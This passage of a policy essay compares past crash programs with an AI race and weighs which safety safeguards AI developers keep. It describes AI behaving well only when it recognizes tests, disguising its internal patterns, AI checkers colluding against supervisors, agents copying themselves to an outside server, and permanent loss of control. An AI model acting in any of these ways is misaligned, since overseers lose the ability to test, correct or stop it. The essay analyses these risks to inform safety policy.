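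*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly warns that a country that races might lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of its AI. The paper also argues that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American crash program might provoke the competition it was supposed to win. It adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that people often misjudge what it can do. American intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet missile force even though missiles are large and can be photographed.

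Staying out of the race doesn't necessarily make a country safe. If a rival is already racing and won't stop, the danger of losing control remains, and the careful country has less influence over how the rival handles it. The trap is therefore a much better argument against starting a race than against keeping up in one that others have started. How far it applies also depends on the kind of AI a country is building. It hardly applies to an AI that repairs software, which wouldn't let anyone dominate the world. It applies fully to an AI meant to find and stop every dangerous project on Earth, because that AI would need the power that makes rivals afraid.

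### Which safeguards AI developers have reason to keep

In earlier crash programs, managers tended to keep a safeguard when a familiar kind of accident would quickly have delayed them, or when someone outside the program could refuse the product. AI developers face these conditions for some safeguards but not others.

A safety margin in AI can mean using a weaker system than the developer could build. Karnofsky suggests AI that doesn't plan many steps ahead, or AI rewarded for plans that people approve of rather than for results. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a wide gap between the abilities that staff must report and those that would stop work. Unlike DuPont's spare channels at Hanford, which made the reactor more useful, this kind of margin makes an AI less useful. Competition therefore gives developers a reason to use it up, as Windscale's managers did when they trimmed the cooling fins.

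Developers have better reasons to test, since a model that misbehaves in public drives customers away. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2025, OpenAI's rules required new safety tests whenever it doubled its models' effective computing power, which also counts better training methods. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. But a powerful AI could do harm during training or while only employees use it, so a test just before release may come too late. NASA also scheduled its review of the Apollo cabin's materials too late.

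Companies have mostly kept staged release despite the hurry. It suits them because it limits misuse that might bring lawsuits and new laws, while still letting them sell to selected customers. However, as the Hugging Face attack showed, it doesn't restrain a developer's own agents.

Outside audit is growing quickly, as it did after the Apollo fire and the Cutter cases. This time nobody had died, but the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation caused an outcry. Anthropic now has embedded evaluators, and Altman has promised that OpenAI will admit them too. Amodei compares them to the regulators' employees who supervise some banks from inside, but Anthropic's evaluators are there because the company invited them.

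The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, could make outside audits normal across the industry. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Four weeks may be enough to find an auditor and sign a contract, but it is hardly enough for the auditor to learn how a company trains its models. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings could leave the accord.

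Stop authority is the weakest of the six. Company leaders can delay a model, as OpenAI's did in August, but they also answer to investors for the schedule. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators verify and report but can't halt anything. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, has called for a law that would let the government block unsafe models, which would give the decision to people who don't profit from a release. In the meantime, a developer could let its safety staff shut down an agent without asking permission.

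That right is of little use if nobody has practiced using it. Hastings-Woodhouse lists emergencies that a government project should plan for, including the theft of a model, a rival's breakthrough and a takeover attempt from within. Company leaders could rehearse these in contingency exercises. In one exercise, a monitoring engineer might see agents copying themselves to an outside server at 2 a.m. The exercise would show whether the engineer knows whom to call, how long that person takes to decide, and whether the shutdown command reaches every copy. Response times can improve a great deal. In its first year, a US government system for urgent intelligence warnings cut the average time they took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

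Monitoring after release is easier for AI than for vaccines in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can record every request. Incident reporting is also improving. Amodei says laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, and the White House has agreed with China on an incident hotline. But records and reporting rules help only if someone notices the harm, and a company may prefer not to look hard for harm that appears slowly and affects strangers.

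### Where the comparison with older programs breaks down

In some ways, AI is easier to make safe than older technologies. Engineers can copy a model and run it through a million tests for far less than the cost of one Saturn V. They can also save its exact state, change one part and try again, which nobody could do with a vaccine volunteer or a burned spacecraft.

They may learn less from those tests than they expect, though, because an AI may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Polio virus could not do this, although debris could hide it. Suppose an AI does something dangerous on one in 100 real occasions. If it behaved the same way in tests, it would have about one chance in 23,000 of passing 1,000 of them. If it recognizes 99 percent of the tests and behaves well in those, only the other ten can reveal the danger, and it has about a 90 percent chance of passing all 1,000.

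Researchers are trying to solve this by studying the patterns inside an AI that produce its behavior, and by having different AI systems check each other. Karnofsky hoped for both in 2022, when people could do little to study those patterns. Neither is certain to work, since an AI might learn to disguise the patterns researchers look for, and the systems checking each other might cooperate against their supervisors.

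In the delay model, suppose that half of Magma's initial 20 percent risk comes from faults that safety work can't reveal. At h = 0.01, the best delay falls from 7.2 months to 4.2, because waiting achieves less, and the best chance of success falls from 89 to 82 percent. Magma should treat this as a reason to find a defense that needs less powerful AI, or to join others in reducing the outside threat, rather than as permission to hurry.

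A dangerous AI would also be harder to recall than any earlier product. Cutter could withdraw its unused vaccine, and each vial could hurt only a limited number of people. An AI's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are a file that a thief can copy and run elsewhere. Without their own government's help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing weights, according to a RAND study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. Copies also share faults, so a million of them could fail together, like interceptors built with the same bad sensor.

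The most important difference from past crash programs is that a failure may be permanent. After their fatal accidents, the American and Soviet space programs could fix their spacecraft and fly again. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that developers who lose control of an AI more capable than people may not get another chance, because nobody could take control back. If that is right, a program can't wait for a disaster to show which safety rules it needs.

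However, smaller failures may come first and give people a chance to learn. Amodei wants every leading AI company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. But warnings are not always enough, since two physicists died at Los Alamos despite two of them.
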